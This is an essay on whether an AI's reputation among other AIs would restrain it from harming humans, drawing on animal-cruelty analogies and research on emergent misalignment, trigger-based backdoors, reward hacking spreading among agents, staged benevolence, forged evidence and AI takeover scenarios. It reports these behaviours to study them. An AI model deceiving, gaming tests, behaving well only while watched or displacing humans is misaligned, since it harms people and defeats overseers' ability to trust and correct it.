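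The ban came too late for most of the dogs already on the farms. Of about 394,000 dogs registered at farms that closed, owners sold about 97% for slaughter or to other traders, and people adopted only 623. Restaurants have switched to other dishes, especially black goat stew. Koreans have changed their minds about dogs but have not given goats the same protection.

In both countries, most of those who condemned the harm had already stopped benefiting from it. The British MPs who voted against baiting could still hunt, and most Koreans who supported the ban did not eat dogs. It is much harder to see who could condemn the harm to chickens without benefiting from it, because nearly everyone still eats them.

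### The norm and the amount of harm

These cases suggest that people lose reputation mainly for departing from their group's norms, and much less for the amount of harm they cause. This would explain why a man can lose his friends for drowning one dog but not for owning a shed of 30,000 chickens, and why meat-eaters resent vegans, who depart from the norm by causing less harm. If a group of AIs had norms that permitted harm to humans, its members could likewise harm humans without losing reputation within the group.

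The cancer researcher in Schweinsberg and colleagues' replication is a difficult case for this account. Her work breaks no norm, so it should not have counted against her, yet participants thought she was colder than the pet groomer.

The groomer's gentleness may explain some of the difference, but observers may also think less of people who harm animals with their own hands, even when they approve of the harm. If so, accepted harm slightly damages the reputations of the people who do the work, but not those of the patients who take the drugs or the customers who buy the meat.

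This kind of penalty also does little for the mice. To protect them, observers would have to withhold something the researcher or her employer needed, and they have little reason to do that while they want the cure.

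## What an AI's treatment of humans would tell other AIs

Some people who hope that AIs will judge one another by how they treat humans have made that argument directly to AIs. Miller, Häggström and colleagues addressed their 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence that neither loves nor hates humans but could use their atoms for something else. They expected it to read the letter before it could destroy anyone.

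Miller and colleagues' main argument about reputation concerns trade. If an AI killed humans and took their possessions, other powerful AIs might see this as a breach of property rights, trust it less and be less willing to trade with it. Keeping humans alive would give prospective partners a sign that they could trust it. Miller and colleagues think the same sign might reassure aliens, who could have picked up Earth's radio signals and so know that humans once existed. They also suggest that an AI which spares its creators may have less to fear from any AIs it creates.

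*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) collects around 40 arguments for sparing humans. Most resemble Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous loss justifies a modest sacrifice. One argument is for a "great universal deal" in which humans, AIs, aliens and later AIs all gain if each generation of AIs preserves the lives and values of those who came before. Another is that the AI may be in a simulation designed to test its benevolence, so it should always behave as if an unseen peer were in control of it.

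The argument about trade assumes that an AI that spares humans is also more likely to keep its bargains with other AIs. The appeal to property rights supports this only if AIs think of humans as owners. Beekeepers take honey that bees have made and stored, but people generally don't think of bees as owners, so they don't think beekeepers are more likely to steal from a shop.

### Kindness to the weak and honesty with the strong

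One reader of the letter rejected this assumption in a comment. The reader argued that an AI could easily be nice to humans who offer nothing in return without cooperating with a superintelligent trading partner, or the reverse, even though the two may seem similar. If so, an AI's kindness to humans is a poor signal of how it will treat its trading partners.

The usual example is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would deal honestly with a powerful rival because the rival could retaliate and trade brings in more steel, but it would take humans apart for their useful atoms because they could not retaliate. Both policies follow from the same goal, so a rival that saw what happened to the humans would have no new reason to expect the AI to cheat.

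If an AI kills humans, a rival AI learns how it treats those who cannot fight back. That matters if the rival expects to fall behind, since it could one day be as weak as the humans were. Killing humans may therefore reveal more about how an AI would treat a weakened partner than about how it would treat an equal. A similar pattern seemed to hold for people who look down on animals, who were more prejudiced against low-status groups than against other groups.

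People's treatment of animals tends to match their treatment of other people because the two have common causes, such as sympathy with suffering, a violent upbringing, a fearless temperament or habit. An AI need not have any of these. It has no childhood, and it need not feel anything when it hears a cry. Its developers could train it separately to negotiate with other AIs and to deal with humans, and success in one would not guarantee success in the other.

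But the reader was considering every possible general AI. The AIs people have built so far are mostly language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and their bad behavior does tend to spread.

### Emergent misalignment

The evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention.

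The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and suggested that humans should be slaves to AI. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

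The eight questions probably exaggerate how often it happens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. In those conversations the assistant wasn't deceiving anybody, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent.

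This supports the first premise of the argument from reputation, that one disposition governs conduct in different settings. But it doesn't show that an AI that mistreats humans also cheats other AIs, which is what a rival AI would want to know. After the model that Betley and colleagues trained had learned to harm its human users, it expressed hostility to humans in general and called AIs inherently superior. Another AI that took these statements at face value might have seen no threat to itself, because the model sided with AIs against humans.

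#### Which bad traits go together

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different kinds of misbehaviour increase together. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, such as wrong legal advice and insecure code, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour. These included deception and anti-human sentiment, which covered wanting power over people and wanting to escape their supervision. None of the eight concerned how a model treats other AIs.

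The table shows the average increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.587 |
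| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on good answers instead, misbehaviour fell slightly on average, so the bad examples must have caused the rise. A single factor accounted for 77.5% of the differences between models given the same training. So a model that became unusually hostile to humans had usually become worse in other ways too.

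Some of that pattern may only reflect how easily each model changes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. A model that doesn't change will score near zero on everything, so including it makes the eight behaviours look more closely connected than they may be.

Deception was one of the two behaviours least correlated with the overall change, at 0.65, compared with 0.89 for anti-human sentiment. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but only slightly more hostile to humans. Before the extra training, the eight models already gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the questions designed to elicit deception, but gave anti-human answers to fewer than 1% of the questions designed to elicit anti-human sentiment.

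A trading partner has more reason to worry about deception than about most other faults. If it had judged these models before the extra training by their attitude to humans, it would have found almost nothing wrong and missed a great deal of deception.

#### Characters learned from human writing

Researchers disagree about why misalignment spreads. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a language model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects one of them as the assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on sabotaged code is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages other people's work is seldom kind and honest otherwise, so the model produces a character who is bad in other ways too.

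Two other studies fit this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the broad misalignment depends on a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training prevented the misalignment, and adding it to an untouched model produced it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on stories about human characters, and the assistants picked up some of the characters' traits.

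If this explanation is right, traits go together in language models because they go together in the people and fictional characters that the models imitate. This would make the comparison with animals more useful for present AIs than the letter's critic allowed. But the explanation might not hold for a much stronger AI that learned mainly by trial and error in pursuit of goals, because such an AI would have less reason to resemble a human character. *The persona selection model* leaves open how complete the account is and how it depends on a model's size and training.

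Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. They used 822 ordinary prompts that a model could answer in an evil way, and measured how closely the original model's internal activity on each prompt resembled its activity on the fine-tuning examples. The closer the resemblance, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning examples and the evil of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such trend.

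Misalignment was about half as common when the examples presented the same content as code instead of advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more brittle than earlier work had suggested, and sensitive to trivial details such as the length of the answers.

These findings mean that an AI's misconduct in one setting would help a rival AI predict its behavior mainly in similar settings. If AIs talk to humans in ordinary language but trade with one another through automated contracts, an AI's mistreatment of humans may be a poor guide to how it trades with other AIs. It would be a better guide if the AI negotiated with humans and other AIs in much the same way.

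#### Stronger models

It is unclear whether the effect grows as models improve. Betley and colleagues found it in about half of the answers from GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, but almost never in answers from weaker models. In the later comparison by Domingues and colleagues, model size made no clear difference, and the two newest models changed the least.

Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they warn that their tests may not predict practical harm. A model that says humans should be slaves is not carrying out a plan. The letter is addressed to a different kind of AI, one that plans carefully and would harm humans only if it expected to gain. Such an AI might easily harm humans and still treat its partners well.

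### Whether kindness spreads too

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested the reverse case in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained a small model on a few thousand invented documents that favoured animal welfare but never mentioned compassion for humans. On a 15-question test, its answers showed more compassion for humans than those of a similar model trained on text about urban density (*p* = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference).

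So in this model, at least, kindness to animals carried over to people. But the training did not significantly change the model's scores on tests of power-seeking or willingness to accept correction. A rival AI would probably care more about those traits than about compassion. The study also used a single small model and made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so some of its results may be due to chance.

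The model's score on a test of animal welfare reasoning fell from 77% to 52% after only 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following training, although its extra compassion for humans survived some further training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) concludes that developers have to preserve such values deliberately at every stage.

Retraining can make any reputation an AI has out of date. A man who beat his horse last year is probably much the same man today, but an AI may have been through several rounds of training since it last dealt with humans. Its record would then come from an earlier version, and observers would need to know how much the later training had changed it.

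### Sparing humans for show

An AI that knows others are watching could treat humans well whatever its character. Turchin hopes for this, and wants to persuade even a paperclip maximiser to "emulate benevolent AI" using a very small part of its resources. If this persuasion always worked, observers could not tell the imitators from AIs that cared about humans.

The letter has the same problem. Miller and colleagues tell the AI that keeping humans would require very little of it and would be a powerful sign of trustworthiness. The AI is more likely to agree if little is required, but the sign is also weaker, because an AI that planned to cheat its partners could keep humans just as easily. In that respect, sparing humans would be more like being kind to one's own dog than like paying for a stray's surgery.

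Publishing these arguments may make sparing humans an even weaker sign of kindness. Any AI that had read the letter would know that others might reward it for sparing humans, and observers who had read it would know this too. When somebody objected that Turchin was too keen to save humanity for his arguments to be good evidence, he replied that an AI should analyse them before discounting them. That is fair for arguments, which anyone can check, but good behaviour is harder to check because the same act can come from kindness or from calculation.

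Other AIs could still learn something from seeing an AI harm humans. Suppose that half of all AIs are trustworthy, and that 95% of the trustworthy ones and 80% of the rest would spare humans. Seeing an AI spare humans should raise observers' estimate of the probability that it is trustworthy only from 50% to 54%, while seeing it harm them should lower the estimate to 20%. An AI that refused to give up even a little to spare humans would seem either not to care what others thought or not to expect to need them. The letter's argument would therefore be stronger as a warning that killing humans would look bad than as a promise that sparing them would look good. But the example assumes that trustworthy AIs are less likely to harm humans, which is the point in dispute.

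Good behaviour in existing models can be misleading. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in harmless training data. After these remedies, general tests no longer detected the problem, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training.

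### The Shepherd Test

If an AI adjusts its behavior in front of rivals, a designed test might reveal more about it than its public record does. Bouneffouf and colleagues describe how one such test, the Shepherd Test, might examine an AI's treatment of weaker agents, but they have not run it.

One example is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. The main robot earns rewards only for keeping the home clean, safe and efficient, and has no rules about how to treat the others. Observers would see whether the main robot frees the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, or keeps the pet away from its charger to save power. They would also ask the main robot to justify what it did.

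Bouneffouf and colleagues want the AI to give a moral account of its conduct, but their formula for passing the test doesn't include that account. They also write that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans, though nothing in the formula ensures this. Because passing requires high scores for using and controlling others, a rival that learned an AI had passed might reasonably become more wary of it.

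A different scoring rule could fix that, and the set-up tells other AIs more of what they would want to know than watching how an AI treats humans, because the weaker agents are machines. If misconduct spreads mainly to similar settings, as Li and colleagues found, neglecting a toy robot should be a better warning to other AIs than neglecting a person.

An AI that recognised the test could still behave well until it ended. Asking the AI to justify its behaviour would not help much, since language models can write a plausible justification for almost anything.

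### Inspection and guarantees

AIs might not have to rely on a rival's conduct at all if they could examine its code, training records and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds).

Early versions of such inspection exist. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. Li and colleagues used the original model and the training data to predict, before the harmful training, which prompts would draw evil answers afterward. Other work, such as *Follow the Gradient* (2026), tries to trace harmful outputs back to the examples that caused them. An AI with these tools and full access to a rival could look directly for signs that the rival would cheat it.

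But the tools are far from reliable. Li and colleagues compared the internal patterns associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. The patterns from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical in direction), but those from models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code model's pattern from the medical model made the medical model more misaligned. An inspector who can recognise one kind of misaligned AI could therefore miss another.

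Access is another obstacle, because an AI that let a rival inspect it would also reveal its secrets and weaknesses. It could show the rival a harmless copy while using a different version, so the rival would need a way to confirm that it was inspecting the version in use.

AIs might not need to judge each other's character if they could guarantee particular deals. The reader who criticised the letter suggested that AIs would look for the signal that used the fewest resources. If they could prove mathematically that they would cooperate, using only a tiny amount of energy, they would have no reason to preserve humanity as evidence of it. Nobody knows how to prove this about all of a complex AI's future conduct, but guaranteeing a single exchange is much easier. Two AIs could use a system that releases both sides' goods at the same moment, or each could leave a deposit that it would lose by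 cheating. Each would then have less need to know how the other treats humans, just as a landlord who holds a deposit has less need to know how a tenant treats his dog.

A partner's deposit offers no protection if the partner becomes strong enough to take it back. An AI that feared this would want to know how its partner treats those it can overpower. The partner's treatment of humans would be some evidence of that, unless it was staged.

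## Whether the judgement of other AIs would protect humans

Suppose other AIs learn something about an AI from how it treats humans. Whether this protects humans depends on the deterrence condition, *p* × *L* > *g*, and therefore on who the other AIs are and what they want.

### Many AIs, a few AIs and one AI

In an example with invented figures, a thousand AIs of similar strength each get most of what they need by trading with the others. One of them could gain 10 units by taking farmland that people live on. Its trade is worth 1,000 units, and partners who account for 5% of that trade would drop it if they found out, so *L* is 50. With an even chance of being found out, its expected loss is 25 units, which is more than it would gain, so it leaves the farmland alone. It would do the same if those partners accounted for just over 2% of its trade.

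That assumes the AI cannot replace the partners it loses. But it has a thousand traders to choose from and can probably find new partners, as disgraced athletes found other clubs and sponsors. If it replaces four-fifths of the lost trade, *L* falls to 10, its expected loss falls to 5, and it takes the land.

There might instead be only three AIs. Each would gain 100 units by displacing humans, and each earns 300 units by trading with the other two. With so few AIs, each would find out what the others did, so *p* is 1. If two of them shunned the third for displacing people, it would lose 300 units, more than it gained. But the two would also lose their trade with it, and they want the land too. Unless one of them has its own reason to object, neither will, so *L* is zero.

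A single dissenter could deter the other two by threatening to stop dealing with them. Each would then lose 150 units, which is more than the 100 they stand to gain. But the dissenter would also give up all 300 units of its own trade, so the others might not believe the threat.

An AI that dominates the world and needs no partners loses nothing if others think badly of it, so it will displace people for even a tiny gain.

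| World | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | *g* | Does reputation restrain the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand equal AIs, lost partners hard to replace | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| A thousand equal AIs, lost partners easy to replace | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Three AIs that all want the land | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | No |
| One dominant AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

Experiments suggest that AIs that depend on one another can enforce cooperation among themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), self-interested language-model agents played the donation game, and no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about how the donor had behaved. These messages increased cooperation, and the agents gradually stopped cooperating with those that kept refusing to help.

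Zhu and colleagues also prove when such cooperation can last. The game must have no known end, and agents must value the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the current one, where *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, the minimum is a third. If everyone knows when the game will end, a good reputation is worthless in the last round, so no one helps. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. AIs that expected one of them to dominate soon might stop caring about their reputations well before that happened.

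Models built for reasoning followed their incentives more closely than ordinary chat models. They cooperated only when reputation made it worthwhile, whereas GPT-4o mini helped in 36% of rounds even without gossip, when it had nothing to gain. Better reasoning would therefore help humans if there were many interdependent AIs, and hurt them otherwise.

Gossip also works less well when observers disagree about what happened. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites research by Hilbe and colleagues in which norms that usually sustain cooperation become unstable once each observer has its own incomplete and error-prone information. These results, like others from the donation game, don't show whether the players would punish harm to an outsider.

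### An exemption for humans

Even a thousand interdependent AIs would not protect humans if they all regarded harming humans as normal. People rarely think worse of a neighbour for buying meat if they buy it themselves. Similarly, AIs might condemn an AI that tortured people for no reason but accept one that cleared a city to build a power station, especially if they all used the power.

Language models have already learned to excuse harms to animals that people commonly excuse. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, showed 17 models about a thousand speciesist remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified remarks about fur as wrong more often (49%) than remarks about meat (28%), and Western opinion tends to differ in the same way. The researchers also asked four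 models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

Newer models seem somewhat more sensitive to animal suffering. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) describes asking chatbots about a farmer who poisons his neighbour's fish farm. In 2023 they usually overlooked the fish's suffering, but by November 2025 ChatGPT mentioned it. The chatbots still readily gave recipes for any animal except cats and dogs.

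The same exemptions appear when models act. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, asked ten models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time, and no model did better. This is partly because the models were following the customers' requests, which the researchers had written the harmful options to match most closely.

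The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time. They tended to avoid the activities that attract the most public criticism (a correlation of 0.58, though across only 13 scenarios). An AI trained on human writing may therefore object to a harm mainly where people have already objected to it in writing.

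People object in writing to harming humans more than to almost anything else, and current AI models reflect this. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models whom to rescue from sinking boats, the models nearly always chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs. Their preference for the human was stronger than that of human adults.

But if the models rank lives by mental ability, they could rank a superintelligent AI above any human. In another dilemma, they had one dose of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee. People favoured the human whatever the two patients' mental abilities. The models had no preference when the abilities were equal, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues are tentative about interpreting this as a ranking by mental ability, because the questions drew attention to ability and might have made it seem more important.

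A model's moral view also has to hold up when the model is given a task. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of simulated tractors harvesting a field. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually using two units of fuel. When the instructions listed morality among the things the crew would be scored on, five of six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6% of the animals. Without that line, all six drove over at least 84%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was a living creature when the line was included, and that it was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when it was not.

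The models disregarded the animals because their instructions did not tell them to consider the animals' welfare, not because anyone had told them that animals did not matter. AIs competing on price in a market might disregard humans for the same reason.

### How an exemption could spread

AI agents quickly learn from one another when cheating will be accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

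Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better before anyone had accepted the cheat. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule before then, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterwards. Objections to harming humans might also work best before the practice becomes established. There may be little time for this, since Anthropic thinks dealings between AI agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

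The study is weaker evidence about reputation than about imitation. Agents had no way to stop working with a cheat, and no selfish reason to, because the cheating did not hurt them. Some may also have copied the cheat because it showed them how to pass the test, not because they thought cheating was acceptable.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never imitated its teammates. It saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in every one. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. A mixed population of AIs might therefore include some that keep objecting after the others have stopped.

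### What humans can do that animals cannot

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants because nobody can propose a deal to an ant, whereas an AI could propose one to a human. It responds to people who doubt that AIs would bargain with humans, who often cite ants as a precedent. Grace thinks ants have plenty to offer. By Grace's rough estimate, a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, which is cheaper than a human cleaner. Ants could also clear out pipes, or leave a house in return for a plate of honey.

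Speech makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still prefer force, as slave owners did with people they could talk to. Grace also accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people, because ants can do things humans cannot, while AIs might one day do everything humans can.

Humans might also not understand what they were agreeing to. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters to protect ants. They end up farming anteaters and releasing them beside the nests. The ants cannot forbid this because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligent AI, but a treaty with one could also fail to forbid harms that humans have no concept of.

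Humans can also report mistreatment, which makes other AIs more likely to learn of it. In Zhu and colleagues' game, other agents learned how a donor had behaved from the recipient's report, which a pig could not give. For this to help, AIs would have to believe the humans. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether 12 models would adopt a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. The models did so 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AIs and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans.

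The models trusted AIs a little more than usual, but the small drop in their trust of humans could be due to chance. Asking them to reason step by step removed most of the effect. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, likewise found no consistent preference for one source over the other among eight models. Present models do not seem to consistently favour AIs over people.

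Humans also have the advantage of owning the land, power stations and chips that AIs depend on. AIs that held property under the same laws might want those laws upheld. But they could enforce property rights only among themselves, as European settlers in North America enforced one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

Humans can use what they own to bargain now, while AIs still depend on them. For example, they could offer AIs legal rights in return for a promise of later protection. Somebody would have to enforce that promise once humans no longer could. If several AIs agreed to punish any AI that broke it, *L* would rise, provided they still wanted to punish the offender by then.

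Most importantly, humans build and train the AIs, whereas hens have no influence on how farmers are raised. Developers can try to produce observers that see harming humans as wrong in itself. If this worked on every AI, reputation would hardly matter, because no AI would want to harm humans. Reputation matters if training works on some AIs and fails on others. In the world of a thousand AIs, well-trained partners that account for just over 2% of a badly trained AI's trade could restrain it if it could not replace them.

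The effects of such training would have to withstand small changes to the prompt. In the tractor experiment, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%, even though the instruction about morality remained.

### When the strong have a reason to look after the weak

An AI might spare humans because it profits from them, whatever other AIs think. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. If people can punish theft, the AI pays for the zinc. If they cannot punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of the zinc so that they stay.

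If they cannot leave either, the AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people with nothing left to gain will produce less. Let *S* be what it gets in the first period by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each period after that, and *T* what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. It prefers the moderate share if

*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *δ* is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, *δ* must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan.

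Even an AI with only one chance to take the zinc might pay for it. People could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until the AI paid in advance, and it could not steal zinc that had not been produced. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

If people can leave an AI, their own opinion of it is the one that matters, because they can compare AIs and work for the one with the better record. A hen cannot choose between farmers this way. Thompson acknowledges that people lose this protection if the AIs agree not to compete.

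The larger weakness is that the argument depends on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. Thompson argues that they would, because even an AI better at everything would save its effort for harder problems, much as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. But workers need food, land and energy, and the AI may have better uses for these. Farmers stopped keeping most of their horses after tractors arrived, even though the horses could still pull ploughs. The AI in the example gets 40 units per period by taxing people, so it would earn more if it could replace them with machines that yielded 50.

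Self-interest also leads owners to protect output more reliably than welfare. Thompson suggests that even an AI that enslaved humans would have reason to feed and heal them. Poultry farmers have the same reason to feed their hens, but Nautilus points out that farm animals can keep growing and laying eggs while suffering from overcrowding.

### What animals have that humans might lack

Many people flinch when they hear a dog yelp, and dislike the man who kicked it before considering whether he is dangerous. Humans probably evolved this sympathy to care for their own young, and some of it extends to animals. An AI observer did not evolve this way, although it may imitate sympathy it learned from human writing.

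Dogs and cats also have millions of owners who love them and quickly condemn anyone who hurts one. South Koreans turned against dog meat as more of them kept dogs. Humans might have no such allies among AIs. A developer could train a personal assistant to favour the person it serves, but the next version might not share that attachment. Affection for a few humans also might not protect the rest, since people who love their dogs still eat pigs.

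Animals are harmed even when nobody intends it, and humans might be too. A company that clears a forest for a road kills many animals without wanting to, and few people think its directors are cruel. AIs that needed land for solar panels could likewise drive people out without wanting to harm them. If every AI were building on that scale, observers would learn almost nothing about any one of them from the clearance.

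Some of the models that Brazilek and colleagues put in charge of tractors showed this kind of indifference. In about 22% of encounters, going around the animal used no extra fuel, yet some models drove over it anyway, usually without any sign of malice. All nine models also drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the farm animals were safer partly because they were worth money. By the same logic, people who worked for an AI might be safer than people who lived independently of it.

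### A message to aliens

A dominant AI has no rivals on Earth to impress, so some people hope it would care how civilisations elsewhere judge it. One proposal is to broadcast a warning to other civilisations that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI. The message would ask them to treat any AI better if it had treated its creators well, and would promise that humans would do the same for those civilisations' AIs.

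A small chance that aliens would hear how an AI treated humans and punish it may not give the AI a reason to spare them. Suppose the AI would give up 1 unit of value by sparing humans and could lose a trillion if aliens were angry. Considering only that punishment, it should spare humans if the chance of it is above one in a trillion. But with chances this small, opposite possibilities matter just as much. Aliens might see an AI that keeps its creators as a threat, because the creators could build another AI, or they might respect only ruthless AIs. Nobody knows which possibilities are more likely, so the expected value could favour either sparing humans or not sparing them.

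Distance weakens the threat further. Supporters suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, because the AI could not soon rule out that someone there was listening. Light takes about 2.5 million years to get there, so a response to the AI's conduct would take at least about 5 million years to arrive. An AI that discounted the future by only one part in a million each year would give that punishment less than 1% of its full weight.

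The aliens would also need a reason to follow the rule. The message offers them a bargain, but if Earth's AI has wiped out or overpowered humanity, no human will be able to keep humanity's side of it. Civilisations that still controlled their AIs could make the same bargain with one another, but they would not need a message from Earth to think of it. The aliens would also have to verify how Earth's AI behaved, and it might be easier for the AI to forge footage of contented humans than to keep humans contented.

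Critics add that the signal would be too faint to detect over such distances, and that older civilisations probably know about Earth already. Supporters answer that the real aim is to influence the AI on Earth, which will know about the message and cannot be certain that nobody received it. But an AI trained on human writing could read about the proposal even if no one sent the message, along with the reasons for thinking that no one would reply.
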